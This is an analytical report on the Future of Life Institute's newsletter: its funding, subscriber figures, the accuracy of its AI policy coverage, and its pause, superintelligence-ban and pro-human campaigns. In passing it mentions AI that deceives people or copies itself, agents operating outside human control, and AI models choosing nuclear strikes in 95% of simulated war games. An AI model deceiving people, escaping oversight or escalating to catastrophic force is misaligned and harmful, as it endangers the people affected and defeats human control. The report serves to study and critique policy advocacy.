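# The Future of Life Institute Newsletter: its AI policy coverage, campaigns, slant and reach

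## What the newsletter is, who publishes it and how many people receive it

The Future of Life Institute Newsletter is a free monthly email about artificial intelligence and other technologies that could do harm on a very large scale. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is a US-based non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Issues in 2026 usually take eight to ten minutes to read and mix AI policy news with FLI's own campaigns, reports, grants and podcast episodes. Journalists and researchers have written a good deal about FLI but very little about its newsletter, so most of the evidence on the newsletter comes from its issues and FLI's web pages.

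### The publisher

A group of scientists and entrepreneurs founded FLI in March 2014. A 2023 copy of Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* lists among the founders Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. By summer 2026, Tegmark was FLI's chair and Aguirre its chief executive. FLI's stated mission is to reduce catastrophic and existential risk from powerful technologies. An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects.

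FLI is a charity under US tax law and is funded by donations. Elon Musk, one of its advisers, paid for a research grants programme that had drawn nearly 300 applications by the spring of 2015 (Galef, 2015, *April 2015 Newsletter*). *Future of Life Institute*, a reference page on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, lists two institutional grants to FLI: $1.9 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These cannot be most of FLI's income, because some of its own grant commitments total about three times as much: $2 million awarded to AI safety researchers in 2018, a $4 million programme announced in the summer of 2024, and more than $1.5 million given to religious projects in 2026. In 2023 its research fellowships were named after Vitalik Buterin, a major donor and co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

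Much of FLI's work is lobbying, so it has a stake in the outcome of much of the policy news it selects for the newsletter. It has an entry in the EU's Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that try to influence EU policy, and it also advocates at the United Nations and in Washington. *FLI December, 2018 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2019) reported that in 2018 an FLI staff member gave a statement on the UN floor about autonomous weapons, more than 240 companies and organisations signed FLI's pledge not to develop such weapons, and California's legislature endorsed the 23 Asilomar Principles, FLI's guidelines for AI. The March 2026 issue, *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?*, announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with FLI on the harms of AI chatbots. It also advertised two jobs on FLI's US policy team, at salaries of up to $195,000.

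### From house bulletin to policy digest

The oldest issue traced so far is Galef's. FLI's archive dates it 1 April 2015, which is slightly too early, because Galef described a 4 April meeting on biotechnology risks as having already happened. There is no evidence that it was the first issue. It is very short, with press coverage of FLI and of AI risk under one heading and FLI's projects and events under another.

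Over the next few years the newsletter grew longer but remained mostly a bulletin about FLI. The *FLI November, 2016 Newsletter* consists largely of articles by FLI's writers about AI safety researchers, along with a podcast on autonomous weapons, a note on a staff member's conference talks and an appeal for volunteer writers. A good part of the *FLI August 2017 Newsletter* is about Tegmark's new book, *Life 3.0*. The December 2018 issue has a list of the talks each staff member gave that year, followed by an appeal for donations. The *FLI June 2020 Newsletter* still has a section on press appearances.

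By 2023, the newsletter had a regular section for policy news. *Don't Look Up!* (Jones, 2023) sorts government and regulatory news by risk area, with AI first and nuclear weapons second, and covers FLI's activities in a separate section. The issue also has a research summary with a note on why the research matters, a reading list, a story from history and a chart of the month. It came out shortly after the pause letter, FLI's March 2023 open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The response to the letter takes up its opening pages. FLI was still using much the same format a year later. *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit*, from May 2024, has governance updates from Brussels, London and Washington, followed by FLI's own news and a reading list.

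The newsletter's present design is more like a news product. Early issues had plain dated titles such as "April 2015 Newsletter", and from at least spring 2023 until spring 2025 titles usually began with "Future of Life Institute Newsletter". In FLI's 2025 archive, the change appears with the issue of 1 May 2025, headlined "Where are the safety teams?". By September of that year, in *AI at the Vatican*, FLI had also replaced the old section headings with the two it still uses, The Big Three and Heads Up.

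Issues usually come out at the very end of the month they cover or at the start of the next, and are identified here by the month they cover. The August 2026 issue, *Dangerously close*, came out on 1 September and is typical. It opens with a welcome line giving the number of subscribers, a request to recommend the newsletter to friends and colleagues, an estimated reading time of nine minutes and three one-line teasers.

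The Big Three, the section of lead items, comes next. The first item was FLI's launch of Exhibit AI, a free online hub that follows more than 200 lawsuits over AI. The second was a joint appeal by the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross for new rules on autonomous weapons. The third was Meta's agreement to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle a child-safety case brought by 47 US states and others. Each item is about a paragraph long, with links and often a block quotation.

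Heads Up is a list of shorter items. In August it covered the European Commission's first use of its enforcement powers over AI developers, a new website that tracks AI agents operating outside human control, an essay by Bill Gates on the world's lack of preparation for AI, and Tegmark's place on *TIME* magazine's list of influential people in AI. The list ended, as it regularly does, with the month's guests on the FLI Podcast. Counting the podcast list as one item, three of the eight entries in that issue were about FLI's own output or people, though the share varies from month to month.

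FLI appears to send the newsletter through the email service beehiiv, though people often call it a Substack. Links in a recent issue carry a beehiiv tag, "_bhlid". FLI publishes issues on a separate newsletter site under its own domain name and also keeps an archive on its main website. The earliest issue found on the newsletter site dates from September 2023, but publishers can usually import old issues when they change services, so when FLI moved to beehiiv is unclear. David Veksler's weekly Substack, *The Future of Life*, may add to the confusion. It is listed in Reletter's directory of newsletters and appears to have nothing to do with FLI.

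FLI also publishes several narrower newsletters. Its newsletter page lists the Autonomous Weapons Newsletter, the EU AI Act Newsletter by Risto Uuk, AI Global Governance Insights, and Not Another Big Tech Stack, a monthly newsletter on AI policy by Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy. Exhibit AI also has a newsletter. The subscriber figures below cover only the main monthly email.

### The subscriber count

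FLI prints a rounded subscriber count at the top of each issue. The count rose in two bursts and then fell.

| Issue month | Subscribers, as printed |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | 27,000+ |
| September 2023 | 40,000+ |
| May 2024 | 43,000+ |
| September 2025 | 44,000+ |
| October 2025 | 60,000+ |
| November 2025 | 65,000+ |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | 70,000+ |
| June and July 2026 | 60,000+ |
| August 2026 | 50,000+ |

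The figure of 27,000 in the first row probably belongs to April 2023. FLI's archive dates Jones's issue 31 March, but Jones wrote about events from April, such as China's draft rules on generative AI. By September, when FLI published *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, the list had grown by about 13,000. It gained only about 4,000 over the next two years.

The second burst of growth was faster. The number of recipients rose from 44,000 in one issue to 60,000 in the next, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* (October 2025). On 22 October, FLI had released its Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a ban on AI that far exceeds human ability across most kinds of thinking until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The number kept growing through *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025) and reached 70,000 in *Wrapping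 up 2025* (2025).

Both bursts of growth came in the months after a much-publicised open letter. A reasonable guess is that people who signed, or who heard of FLI through the coverage, joined the mailing list. Only the timing supports this, since FLI did not say in these issues where its new subscribers came from.

FLI kept printing the figure 70,000+ for five more months, in *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken* (2026), *DoW vs. Anthropic*, the March issue, *Mythos rattles Washington, Wall St., and Westminster* and, in May, *Pope Leo XIV on AI*. The figure fell to 60,000+ in the June issue, *What does global governance of AI look like?*, and stayed there in July's, *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026). It fell again to 50,000+ in August.

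If FLI rounds down to the nearest ten thousand, the list held between 70,000 and 79,999 addresses in May and between 50,000 and 59,999 in August, so it could have lost anywhere from about 10,000 to about 30,000. Even a loss of 10,000 is large for three months in which AI was constantly in the news.

FLI did not explain the drop in any of the three summer issues, and the cause is unknown. Publishers of email newsletters commonly purge addresses whose owners have stopped opening the messages, partly because spam filters are more likely to block mail sent to a list full of dead addresses. A purge would fit a drop in large steps and a list that had recently added many people through a petition. But ordinary cancellations or a new way of counting could produce the same printed figures. The difference matters for judging the newsletter's reach, because a purge would remove almost no readers, while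 mass cancellations would mean that people who had been receiving the newsletter no longer wanted it.

FLI's website gives three different subscriber figures. In November 2026 its newsletter page promised a monthly email to "our 40,000+ subscribers" and also invited visitors to join "70,000+ others". Sign-up boxes on old issues in the archive say 20,000+. FLI has probably not kept these figures up to date. The first two match what it printed in September 2023 and the winter of 2025–26 respectively, and the page still describes the EU AI Act as a proposed law, although the act received final legislative approval in May 2024. Another possibility is that the 70,000 covers everyone on any of FLI's mailing lists. Either way, the figures printed in the issues are better evidence, because FLI has updated them over time.

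The Center for AI Safety, another US non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, publishes the *AI Safety Newsletter* on Substack, where its sign-up page showed over 23,000 subscribers in 2026. FLI's list was still more than twice as long in August, even after shrinking. But the Center publishes more often, roughly every two weeks, with issues on 6 July, 21 July and 4 August 2026. At two issues a month, it sends about 46,000 emails, close to FLI's 50,000. Both subscriber counts come from the publishers or their email service, and no outside body audits either.

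The subscriber count may include people who never open the email. FLI doesn't give an open rate in these issues, and even a published rate would be rough. Email services estimate opens by counting how often a tiny image in the message loads, and some mail programs load images automatically, even if nobody reads the message. The subscriber count also leaves out people who don't subscribe, who can read the issues on the web or receive one from a friend.

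FLI gives no breakdown of readers by country or occupation, so the total can't be used to tell whether they are mostly students or legislative aides, for example. Judging by the contents, FLI seems to hope to reach doctoral students who might apply for a fellowship, job-seekers in Washington, US voters willing to contact Congress, and artists who might enter a contest. But the contents are poor evidence of who actually opens the email.

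Influence is even harder to infer from the number of subscribers. In November 2025 FLI asked its US readers to use an online form to urge their representatives to oppose a measure that would have overridden state AI laws. A month later it told readers that Congress had defeated the attempt after a public backlash, but it did not say how many subscribers had filled in the form.

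## How it reports AI policy, checked against the public record

Most of the claims checked here in FLI's policy items agree with the public record, and the errors are mostly small. The omissions matter more, especially when items leave out deadlines or don't follow up on what happened next. These checks cover only a few subjects, so they can't give an error rate for an archive that goes back to at least 2015. That would take a random sample, and nobody appears to have drawn one.

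### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and restricts others it classes as high-risk, such as generating credit scores. It also places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and include the models behind chatbots. The Center for AI Safety's *EU Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Act as the world's most significant law regulating AI.

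In 2025 FLI covered the Act mainly through the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to how developers of general-purpose models can comply. FLI's archive lists an update on the code in the May 2025 issue. The final version came out on 10 July, and FLI called it "A Win for Safe AI in Europe!" in the July issue, *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?* (2025). FLI said that thirteen independent experts had written the code after a consultation with more than 1,000 stakeholders. The code asks companies to assign clear internal responsibility for risks such as AI that deceives people or copies itself, and to support whistleblowers.

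FLI also complained that the code had no mechanism for regular or emergency updates, so parts of it could go out of date as AI advanced. The complaint was fair, because Article 56 of the Act requires the EU's AI Office to encourage reviews of such codes "as appropriate" but sets no timetable.

The July item was less exact about who had signed. FLI listed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alongside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and called Meta "a notable holdout". According to the European Commission's list of signatories, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright, but FLI didn't mention this.

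FLI's 1 August 2025 issue also didn't mention that the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would take effect the next day. The law firm Lewis Silkin had given the date two weeks earlier in *AI regulation update* (2025).

A year later FLI got the same date wrong. The August 2026 issue covered the Commission's first use of its enforcement powers, an order to leading developers to explain how they handle copyright, safety and cybersecurity. FLI wrote that this came "just weeks after" the rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply. The rules had already applied for a year, but the Commission's power to enforce them, including with fines, began only on 2 August 2026. FLI's error suggests that the Commission acted when companies had barely had time to comply, though they had had a year.

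The rest of the item agrees with the Act. FLI told readers that companies must answer and could face "hefty fines". Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and information from a developer, which must supply them. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. FLI did not name the developers that received the demand.

FLI promises on its newsletter page to cover significant policy developments in "the US, EU, and international institutions", but the eleven issues from September 2025 to July 2026 have no news item about the AI Act. They mention European rules only in passing, as in December 2025, when FLI compared companies' safety practices with the Code of Practice.

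FLI's monthly readers therefore missed a major change to the Act. In July 2025 the chief executives of several large European companies, including ASML and Airbus, urged the Commission to pause implementation for two years. A spokesperson replied that there would be no pause and no grace period, according to *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer. But on 19 November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The package entered into force on 27 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists the final deal among that summer's main transatlantic policy moves.

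None of the ten issues from November 2025 to August 2026 mentions the EU's delay to its rules for high-risk AI systems. The last two omissions are the hardest to understand, because FLI published the July issue five days after the delay became law, and in August it told readers only that the EU was getting tougher. The EU was getting tougher with developers of general-purpose models, but it had just given companies with high-risk systems more time. A compliance officer who relied on the newsletter could have been working towards the wrong deadline.

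FLI's separate EU AI Act Newsletter, which Risto Uuk writes every two weeks, goes into much more detail. Number 84, *Trump vs Global Regulation*, describes a letter in which OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they signed the EU's Code of Practice or entered a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Under that proposal, signing a voluntary European code could have helped a company satisfy American state law, which FLI's monthly item on the code did not mention. The same issue covers an analysis of whistleblowing under the Act, co-written by Santeri Koivula, an EU fellow at FLI.

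FLI may leave this sort of detail to Uuk on purpose. If so, it could direct readers to him more often. In August 2026 it followed its item on autonomous weapons with an invitation to subscribe to the Autonomous Weapons Newsletter, but the AI Act item in the same issue has no similar invitation.

### US preemption

The newsletter's most persistent US policy story has been preemption, in which a federal law or rule overrides state laws. FLI has campaigned against preemption throughout.

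In its June issue, *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025), FLI wrote that the budget bill the House of Representatives passed on 22 May 2025 contained a ten-year moratorium "banning states from passing their own AI laws". This understated the measure's scope, even though FLI opposed it. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing any law or regulation on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, including existing laws.

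FLI correctly reported that the Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, and called the vote "a striking show of unity". But the vote is weak evidence of how many senators opposed preemption in principle, because the 99 included some who would have accepted a form of it. The law firm Mintz explained in *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) that senators had been discussing a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and tied it to federal broadband money, while letting states enforce general laws that did not place an undue burden on AI. When the compromise collapsed, even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it from the bill.

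FLI's June item doesn't mention the compromise. FLI used the vote as an argument again in the July, November and December issues.

By November 2025, supporters of preemption were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill. FLI called this an attempt by AI companies to "sneak" in a late clause, and asked US readers to contact their representatives. It also told them that Americans in both parties "reject preemption by a 3-to-1 margin". The item's text omits the pollster, date and question wording, and it remains unclear which poll FLI meant.

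The missing wording matters because answers about preemption depend heavily on the alternative offered. Two months earlier, FLI had reported a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a US research group that favours tighter rules on AI. Respondents of all ages and both parties agreed that Congress should prioritise protecting children over stopping states from regulating AI companies. That result is unsurprising, and a question that sets preemption against child safety can't show what people think of, for instance, a single national standard. Nothing in either issue connects this survey to the 3-to-1 figure.

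FLI's November item also cited as evidence a letter from over 260 state legislators. This may be the letter against the ten-year moratorium that FLI mentioned in June, when it gave the figure as 260. If so, the signatories were objecting to the earlier proposal, although most of them would probably have disliked the new one too.

Congress left preemption out of the defence bill, and on 11 December President Trump signed an executive order instead. FLI accurately summarised the order's main effect, which was to direct federal agencies to discourage "burdensome" state AI laws, for example by withholding federal funding or challenging them in court. FLI also called the order "legally dubious" without explaining why. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a president can't override state law without an act of Congress or a rule that an agency makes under one. The order therefore left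 every state AI law in force, so the phrase "preemption by executive fiat", which FLI quoted from its head of US policy, Michael Kleinman, overstates its effect.

The Center for AI Safety's *Trump's preemption executive order* explains that the order told White House advisers to draft a national AI law that would override conflicting state rules but exempt state laws on child safety, AI infrastructure and states' own use of AI. FLI did not mention these exemptions. This was a serious omission, because Kleinman's statement listed children first among those threatened by unregulated AI.

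FLI's distrust of the White House looked better founded two months later, in February 2026, when FLI reported that the administration was "categorically opposed" to Utah's HB 286. The bill focused on child safety and would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans. It also covered transparency more generally, so the White House could oppose it without breaking the letter of the child-safety exemption, but the exemption was evidently narrower in practice than it might have sounded.

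FLI is not very good at following up on its stories. In December 2025 it celebrated New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to explain how they manage risks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. (FLI gave the penalties as "$1 million+", but New York's governor had announced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.) FLI promised to keep readers "in the loop" about how the executive order might affect the act, but didn't return to the question in the next eight issues. In May 2026 it reported that the Illinois House had passed SB 315, which would require yearly independent audits of developers' safety disclosures, and looked forward to the governor's signature. It didn't say in its June, July or August issues whether he had signed the bill.

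Preemption was still unsettled in June 2026. FLI reported that more than 200 state legislators had urged Congress to drop a proposed three-year ban on state AI laws. According to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*, the White House was reportedly also negotiating a deal that month in which it would support child-protection measures for social media and AI in return for preemption of some state AI laws. FLI's item leaves this out. The talks were significant because the coalition FLI had celebrated a year earlier included more than 140 organisations working on children's online safety and related causes, and such a deal could split them from the other opponents of preemption. Neither of the next two issues has an item on preemption.

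### Military AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology

Military AI gets steadier coverage than Europe does. Every issue from February to August 2026 has at least one item on military AI. In March, for instance, FLI covered opposition to the reported use of AI in planning strikes in the Iran war. It also passed on a finding by the monitoring group Airwars and *The Independent* about a 20-year-old student whom US forces killed in Iraq in 2024. FLI said the case was the first in which a government had officially accepted killing a civilian in an AI-enabled attack.

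The most prominent recent item on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, covers the 25 August 2026 joint appeal by UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross. FLI quoted their warning about "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" and explained that they wanted both prohibitions and restrictions. The Red Cross has argued for both since 2021, calling for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably and limits on the others.

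FLI did not mention that Guterres and Spoljaric had made a similar appeal in October 2023, when they asked states to finish negotiating a binding treaty by 2026. Without that history, readers could easily have taken the later appeal for a new initiative rather than a sign that states were about to miss the deadline.

Some of the military items are imprecise. In February FLI wrote that Anthropic, in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, "stood firm that AI shouldn't control weapons". Anthropic's position was narrower. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to fully autonomous weapons because current models were not reliable enough, but called partially autonomous ones vital to defending democracies. FLI also attributed the "supply chain risk" label to the White House, although Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced it.

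In June, FLI reported on the UN's annual review of children in armed conflict under a heading that described record harm as "amplified by AI targeting". It quoted the review on "the risks owed to the growing integration of artificial intelligence into targeting processes". That phrase does not establish how many violations AI contributed to, and FLI gave no number.

Nuclear and biological risks get much less space and usually appear because of a connection with AI. Apart from passing mentions, the twelve issues from September 2025 to August 2026 contain six entries on these risks.

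| Issue month | Entry | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | The Doomsday Clock moves to 85 seconds to midnight | One of several dangers listed |
| January 2026 | Podcast highlights: how a nuclear war could unfold | None stated |
| February 2026 | AI models use nuclear weapons in simulated war games | Main subject |
| April 2026 | AI models answer a congressman's questions about nuclear bombs | Main subject |
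| August 2026 | Podcast: attack and defence in biosecurity | Main subject |
| August 2026 | Podcast: the first 24 hours of a bioweapon attack | None stated |

The two entries with no stated connection both feature the author Annie Jacobsen on FLI's podcast. So in a year, FLI ran no separate news item on nuclear arms control or on rules for dangerous biological research.

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses the Doomsday Clock to show how near its experts think humanity is to catastrophe. FLI correctly reported that the *Bulletin* had moved the clock four seconds closer to midnight, but added that this was "the closest humanity has ever been to global catastrophe". It was the closest the clock had ever been to midnight, but the clock doesn't track every crisis. It stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. FLI gave the *Bulletin*'s reasons in a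 single quotation listing nuclear risk, climate change, AI and biosecurity, and did not say what had got worse in any of them.

The war games in the February issue are also hard to interpret from FLI's summary. King's College London ran simulated crises with AI systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the systems used nuclear weapons in 95% of scenarios. FLI's teaser was "AI defaults to nukes almost every time". The summary omitted the number of games, how the models' options compared with those in a real crisis, and the size of the strikes, which could range from a single battlefield weapon to an all-out exchange.

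FLI used to cover these subjects more. In one early issue, it reported that a White House moratorium had stopped about 12 projects in gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. It also noted that a major bird flu research group had not vaccinated its researchers against the virus, and that the treaty banning biological weapons has no enforcement mechanism. In 2023 Jones described how the biologist Matthew Meselson helped to ban biological weapons. As late as July 2025, FLI marked the 80th anniversary of the first nuclear test, though mainly to introduce a post by The Elders, a group of former leaders, on how AI could make nuclear war more likely.

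Because the newsletter has narrowed its focus, readers who expect it to cover extreme risks in general may miss news about some of them. New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026, three days after FLI published its Doomsday Clock item. Neither the issue with that item nor the next one mentions the treaty.

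## How it promotes FLI's campaigns and grants

FLI's campaigns have broadened since 2023. It first asked AI labs for a six-month pause, then called for a ban on superintelligence with conditions for lifting it, and in 2026 gathered a political coalition behind 33 principles. FLI got neither the pause nor the ban, although both had supporters in Congress by September 2026. The newsletter usually covers a campaign one to four weeks after its launch, so FLI seems to use it more to keep supporters involved than to launch campaigns.

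### The pause letter

The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that included all the main developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't quickly agree to pause. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules.

Jones opened the March 2023 issue with a list of responses to the letter, under the heading "Open Letter Impact!". Twelve members of the European Parliament had called for a global summit and special rules on foundation models, the large models behind chatbots. The leaders of three international standards bodies had cited the letter, and a US Senate subcommittee had discussed it at a hearing. None of these responses was the pause the letter had called for. The European lawmakers' response was also more mixed than Jones made it sound,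 since they agreed with the letter's core message but disagreed with some of its more alarmist statements. Jones didn't ask readers to sign the letter, but pointed them to an interview with Tegmark and a policy brief.

The labs did not pause in 2023. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it later said outperformed GPT-4 on most benchmarks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he criticised the letter and did not agree to its terms. Musk signed the letter and then started his own AI lab, as AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) points out.

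FLI acknowledged in the September 2023 issue that "a pause never materialized" and that competition between AI companies had intensified. It still credited the letter, which by then had more than 30,000 signatures, with "kickstarting the conversation around existential risks from AI". The letter probably contributed a lot, but public interest in AI was already rising fast because ChatGPT had come out less than four months before it. FLI also shifted its appeals from the labs to governments, releasing a video that urged US lawmakers to regulate AI and asking the countries attending that November's UK AI Safety Summit to accept the need for binding law.

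The newsletter returned to the idea of a pause in January 2026, when it reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would support one if other countries and companies joined in. Amodei had rejected slowing down, arguing that Anthropic's competitors were racing ahead and nobody could enforce an agreement. In reply, Aguirre proposed assurance contracts, in which each company's promise takes effect only once enough others have made the same one. These contracts would remove the danger of stopping alone, but they don't answer Amodei's point about enforcement, because a company could still sign and then cheat.

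A teaser in the June issue read "Anthropic, OpenAI suggest a pause may be needed". According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), Anthropic had suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided that the company's global peers agreed and there was a way to enforce it.

In July FLI linked these statements, and a letter in which more than 1,300 AI company employees asked for tools to slow down, to its own campaign "three years on". The link is real but loose, because in 2023 FLI wanted the labs to stop immediately, whereas the people it now quoted wanted to be able to slow down later, and only together.

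By September 2026 the demand had reached Congress. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren came out for a pause on 16 September. No industry-wide pause was in force. On 28 September, according to FLI's home page, Brakel also called for pressure on AI companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

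### The Superintelligence Statement

Unlike the pause letter, the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 has no time limit and covers only superintelligence, rather than every system more powerful than GPT-4, a threshold many models had passed by then. Its single sentence doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a "broad scientific consensus" on safety, or how much public support would count as "strong". People with very different politics can easily sign a text this short, but a government would have to settle both questions before turning it into law.

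FLI made the Statement the lead item of the October 2025 issue. It listed eight Nobel laureates, seven former members of Congress and various entertainers among the signatories, and was especially pleased to have both Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. This time it did ask readers to act: "Sign here if you wish to join the call, and please share!" It also recommended a YouTube video on why people should sign. FLI repeated the appeal in November, when it reported more than 120,000 signatures.

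The October signature total is "Over 65,000" in the headline but "almost 65,000" in the item itself. The difference is trivial, but it suggests that FLI rounded up for the headline.

None of these totals shows how many signatures the newsletter produced. FLI had collected almost all of the first 65,000 before the October issue went out, so that issue's appeal can't have produced them. The total then rose by about 55,000 in a month. FLI had sent the October issue to a little over 60,000 people, so roughly nine in ten would have had to sign to account for the whole rise, and almost no mass email gets a response like that. If one recipient in twenty signed, which would still be a good result, the newsletter supplied about 3,000 signatures.

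People had many other ways to hear about the Statement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) came out on the day of the launch, and FLI listed coverage by the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post*. Rival newsletters also covered it, including the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, which put the number of signatures at over 50,000. The Statement probably also brought the FLI newsletter some of its subscribers.

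Open petitions also attract duplicates and jokes. In the first days of the pause letter, someone signed it in the name of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said publicly that he hadn't signed it. FLI could show the newsletter's contribution more clearly by publishing how many readers clicked "Sign here", which email services normally record, but it hasn't done so in these issues.

### The pro-human coalition

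In 2026 FLI moved from collecting signatures to building an alliance. It began with a secret meeting at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, where about 90 political, religious and labour leaders didn't know who else was coming until they walked in. This account comes from *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a Verge article republished by the Institute for Family Studies. The article dates the meeting to early January, but the document the meeting produced is dated 26–28 January.

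Before FLI published that document, it launched an advertising campaign named Protect What's Human. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, wrote on 9 February that FLI could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Three weeks later, in the newsletter's February issue, FLI described a "multimillion dollar campaign" to rally Americans in support of regulating AI, without naming the states or the spending limit. It invited readers to share one of the advertisements and the campaign's social media channels.

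All five states had US Senate elections in November 2026, but so did 30 others, so the elections are weak evidence of why FLI chose them. FLI told AFP that people there were already feeling AI's economic effects. After the election it published a statement by Kleinman on the Senate results, headed "The pro-human movement is winning". It is unknown whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote or opinion, and the March, July and August issues don't report how much FLI had spent.

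FLI's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) came out on 4 March. Accounts of its length differ. In the March issue FLI told readers that it contained 33 principles, and NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs on AI* (2026) gives the same number, but AFP counted 34. The text supports FLI:

| Theme | Principles |
|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 |
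| Protecting the human experience | 7 |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 |
| Total | 33 |

The conditional ban on superintelligence is the third principle under the first theme, in nearly the same words as the Statement. It appears alongside demands that have little to do with extinction, such as labels on AI-generated content, testing chatbots for their effect on suicidal users, privacy rights, and criminal penalties for executives whose products cause catastrophic harm. A teachers' union or an evangelical group can therefore join because it is worried about children, and its name then also counts as support for the ban.

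The drawback is that an endorsement doesn't commit anyone to much. Signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles, and the Project Liberty Institute, one of the better-known organisations on the list, added a note that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work. The public list of organisations also contains duplicates, with AI Safety UAE and the Transparency Coalition each appearing twice.

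FLI published a survey of 1,004 likely US voters alongside the Declaration. In FLI's *New Poll* (2026), 80% preferred a future in which humans stay in charge, children are safe and companies answer for harm, while 10% preferred fast progress with few rules. The comparison is lopsided because the first option combines several popular ideas. The 69% who agreed with the superintelligence ban are better evidence, since FLI asked about the ban separately and only 9% disagreed. But FLI described the ban as lasting until scientists agreed that the technology was safe, and mentioned no drawbacks, such as falling behind China.

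The March item listed famous endorsers and the five themes, and included an explanatory video. FLI didn't use the item to ask readers to add their names, though they could do so on the Declaration's website.

The coalition's largest event so far was the Pro-Human Assembly, which FLI held in Washington on 15 September 2026. FLI says more than 650 people came, which is consistent with *The New York Times*'s estimate of several hundred. FLI did not mention the event in the August issue, published two weeks earlier, perhaps because it was mainly for invited guests. FLI devoted the whole September issue to the assembly, under the headline "What do Bernie and Bannon agree on?"

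Independent reporting suggests that Sanders and Bannon agreed on the problem but not on the solution. Both wanted tougher rules on AI and less power for technology companies. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party and cut off its supply of American chips, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026). Doing both would be hard because a treaty needs China's cooperation. They also differed on domestic action. Sanders was about to introduce his bill, while Bannon thought Congress was too slow and said, in a Reuters quotation that Stan shared with readers, "This is going to have to be executive action".

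Warren backed a pause a day after the Assembly, but the timing alone doesn't show that FLI persuaded her. Sanders and Casar had announced the bill earlier that month, before the Assembly. The Assembly's clearest result was publicity for a demand that some politicians had already taken up.

### The AI Safety Index

FLI uses the AI Safety Index, a report card on AI companies that comes out about twice a year, to keep pressure on them between campaigns. In the July 2026 issue, FLI presented the fourth edition as the work of "a panel of independent experts" and named three of them: Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Sneha Revanur, the founder of the advocacy group Encode; and Robert Trager, a specialist in AI governance at Oxford. The panel graded nine companies.

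The newsletter left out most of the grading method. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains that seven outside reviewers graded companies on 37 indicators in six categories, relying largely on public material and company disclosures. A company that publishes a lot about its safety work therefore has an advantage over one that does similar work but discloses little, although openness is arguably part of being safe.

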